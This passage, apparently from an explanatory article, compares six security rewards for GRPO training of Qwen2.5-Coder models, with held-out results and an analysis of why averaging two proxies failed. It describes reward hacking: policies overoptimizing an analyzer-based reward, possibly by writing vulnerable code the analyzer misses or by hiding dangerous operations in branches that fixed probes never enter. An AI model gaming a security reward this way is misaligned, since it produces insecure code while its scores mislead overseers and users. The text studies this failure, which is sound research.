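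FALCON's advantage was also large on SecCodeBench-V2, where it raised func-sec@1 by 22.5 to 24 points for three GPT-5.4 models. It was much smaller on SusVibes, where agents edit whole projects. There, FALCON raised the share of tasks that passed the security criteria by 3 to 5 points, averaged over three agent frameworks, and the best of the four models still passed only about 25%. A flaw in a large project may depend on settings or on several parts working together, so it is probably harder for an attacker to reach.

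### Six rewards on the same tasks

For the training comparison, Le and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Coder models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and the 655 training tasks in SecCodePLT+, the dataset from the REAL experiments. They trained with GRPO, using eight rollouts per task, 50 passes over the data and a small KL penalty. The reward was

r = 0.5 · f + 0.5 · s

where f is the share of unit tests passed and s is the security score. Only s differed between the six settings. Three used a single signal: REAL's analyzer, which traces untrusted data through the source code; SecCodePRM, the model that scores programs step by step; or FALCON. The other three averaged two of these signals.

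The dataset's own functional and security tests graded the models on 164 held-out tasks. Each setting had three runs with different random seeds:

| Security signal | 3B: func-sec@1 (%) | 7B: func-sec@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| REAL's analyzer | 38.8 | 57.1 |
| SecCodePRM | 29.5 | 54.5 |
| FALCON | 49.3 | 68.7 |
| REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM | 38.0 | 56.9 |
| FALCON and REAL's analyzer | 57.3 | 70.9 |
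| FALCON and SecCodePRM | 52.0 | 77.3 |

All six policies increased their own training reward, so none of the lower scores came from a failure to optimize it. FALCON alone beat REAL's analyzer by about 17 held-out tasks at 3B and 19 at 7B.

At 3B, the policies trained with REAL's analyzer or SecCodePRM alone eventually got worse on the held-out tests while their rewards kept rising. This is overoptimization, which REAL's original experiments couldn't have detected because they had no held-out measure of security for these models.

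Func-sec@1 may have fallen because the policies learned to write vulnerable code that the analyzer accepts, or because they wrote safer code that worked less often. Le and colleagues don't report function and security separately for these runs, so the cause is unclear.

SecCodePRM's result shows that high accuracy on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that a reward will work well in training. Yu and colleagues report that it classified 96.8% of functions correctly on paired examples from PrimeVul, yet it was the weakest of the three single rewards in FALCON. Scoring was harder in FALCON because the policy produced new programs and learned to favor whichever ones scored well, whereas PrimeVul had apparently supplied some of SecCodePRM's training data. Yu and colleagues had suggested using SecCodePRM in reinforcement learning but hadn't tested it there.

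### Why two proxies failed together

Combining several imperfect rewards is a common remedy for overoptimization, because a policy should find it harder to exploit all of them at once. Averaging REAL's analyzer with SecCodePRM gave slightly worse results than the analyzer alone at both sizes. Adding FALCON to either one gave better results than that reward alone or FALCON alone.

The kind of mistake each signal makes could explain this. Suppose a group contains four programs that all pass the unit tests. One is secure and satisfies both REAL's analyzer and FALCON, and each of the other three exposes a mistake by one of them. Their GRPO advantages would be:

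| Working program | REAL's analyzer | FALCON | Both, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, with no warnings | +1.00 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| Insecure, in a form the analyzer misses | +1.00 | −1.73 | −0.58 |
| Insecure, in a way no probe tests | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| Secure, but wrongly flagged by the analyzer | −1.00 | +0.58 | −0.58 |

Each signal alone reinforces an insecure program. Their average reinforces only the secure program that neither signal penalizes, but it also discourages the safe program that the analyzer wrongly flags.

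Averaging two signals helps less when both miss the same flaws. REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM both evaluate source code, and Yu and colleagues took some of SecCodePRM's training labels from static analyzers such as CodeQL, so the two signals' errors may overlap. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has compared the errors program by program.

It's also unclear whether FALCON works better with REAL's analyzer or with SecCodePRM. The analyzer gave the higher score at 3B and SecCodePRM did at 7B, but with only three runs per setting, that reversal may be due to chance.

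### A missing run with tests alone

The comparison has no model trained on unit tests alone, so it can't show how much any of the security signals added. This gap matters most for FALCON, because in many groups its reward may have been no different from a reward for passing tests.

To save time, Le and colleagues generated the probes once, before training. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, read solutions from the untrained models and wrote a fixed set of probes for each task. Le and colleagues don't report how often its attacks succeeded. GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest attacker in their other experiment, exposed a violation in at most 17% of tasks, although it was attacking code from a much stronger model.

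If no probe finds a violation in any of a task's eight rollouts, every rollout gets a security score of 1 and the reward is 0.5 · f + 0.5. Halving the test score f and adding a constant doesn't change GRPO's normalized advantages, so the task trains the model exactly as the pass-rate reward would.

Part of FALCON's lead could therefore come from interfering less with learning to write working code. More working code would raise func-sec@1 even if the share of working programs that were secure stayed the same. The policies trained with FALCON also stayed closer to their starting model. That may mean training pushed them less toward strange ways of satisfying the reward, but a security score that rarely changes would also keep them close.

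REAL's original results count against this explanation. Adding the analyzer to the unit tests there reduced the share of working programs on the same dataset by only 2 or 3 points for the 3B and 7B models. If the analyzer reduced functionality as little here, most of FALCON's lead would have to come from security. A run with tests alone, graded the same way, would resolve the question.

Giving full reward for "no evidence" also lets a policy raise its security score without resisting a probe, by changing the program so that the probe no longer reaches the relevant code. The unit tests limit this, because the program's main functions must keep working under the expected names to pass. But the policy can still move a dangerous operation into a branch that the fixed probes never enter.

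With fixed probes, a model can also learn to block only the attacks they contain, as it can with a fixed set of security tests. Le and colleagues acknowledge that reusing probes may encourage this specialization, and they leave regenerating the probes during training to future work.

The held-out tests might not reveal the shortcut. Like FALCON, they check a program by running it on attack input, and both may rely on the same familiar attacks, so they test REAL's analyzer and SecCodePRM more strictly than they test FALCON. Le and colleagues also developed FALCON and ran the competing rewards in their own setup, using GRPO instead of REAL's original PPO. In a fairer trial, another team would attack the finished programs with newly written probes.
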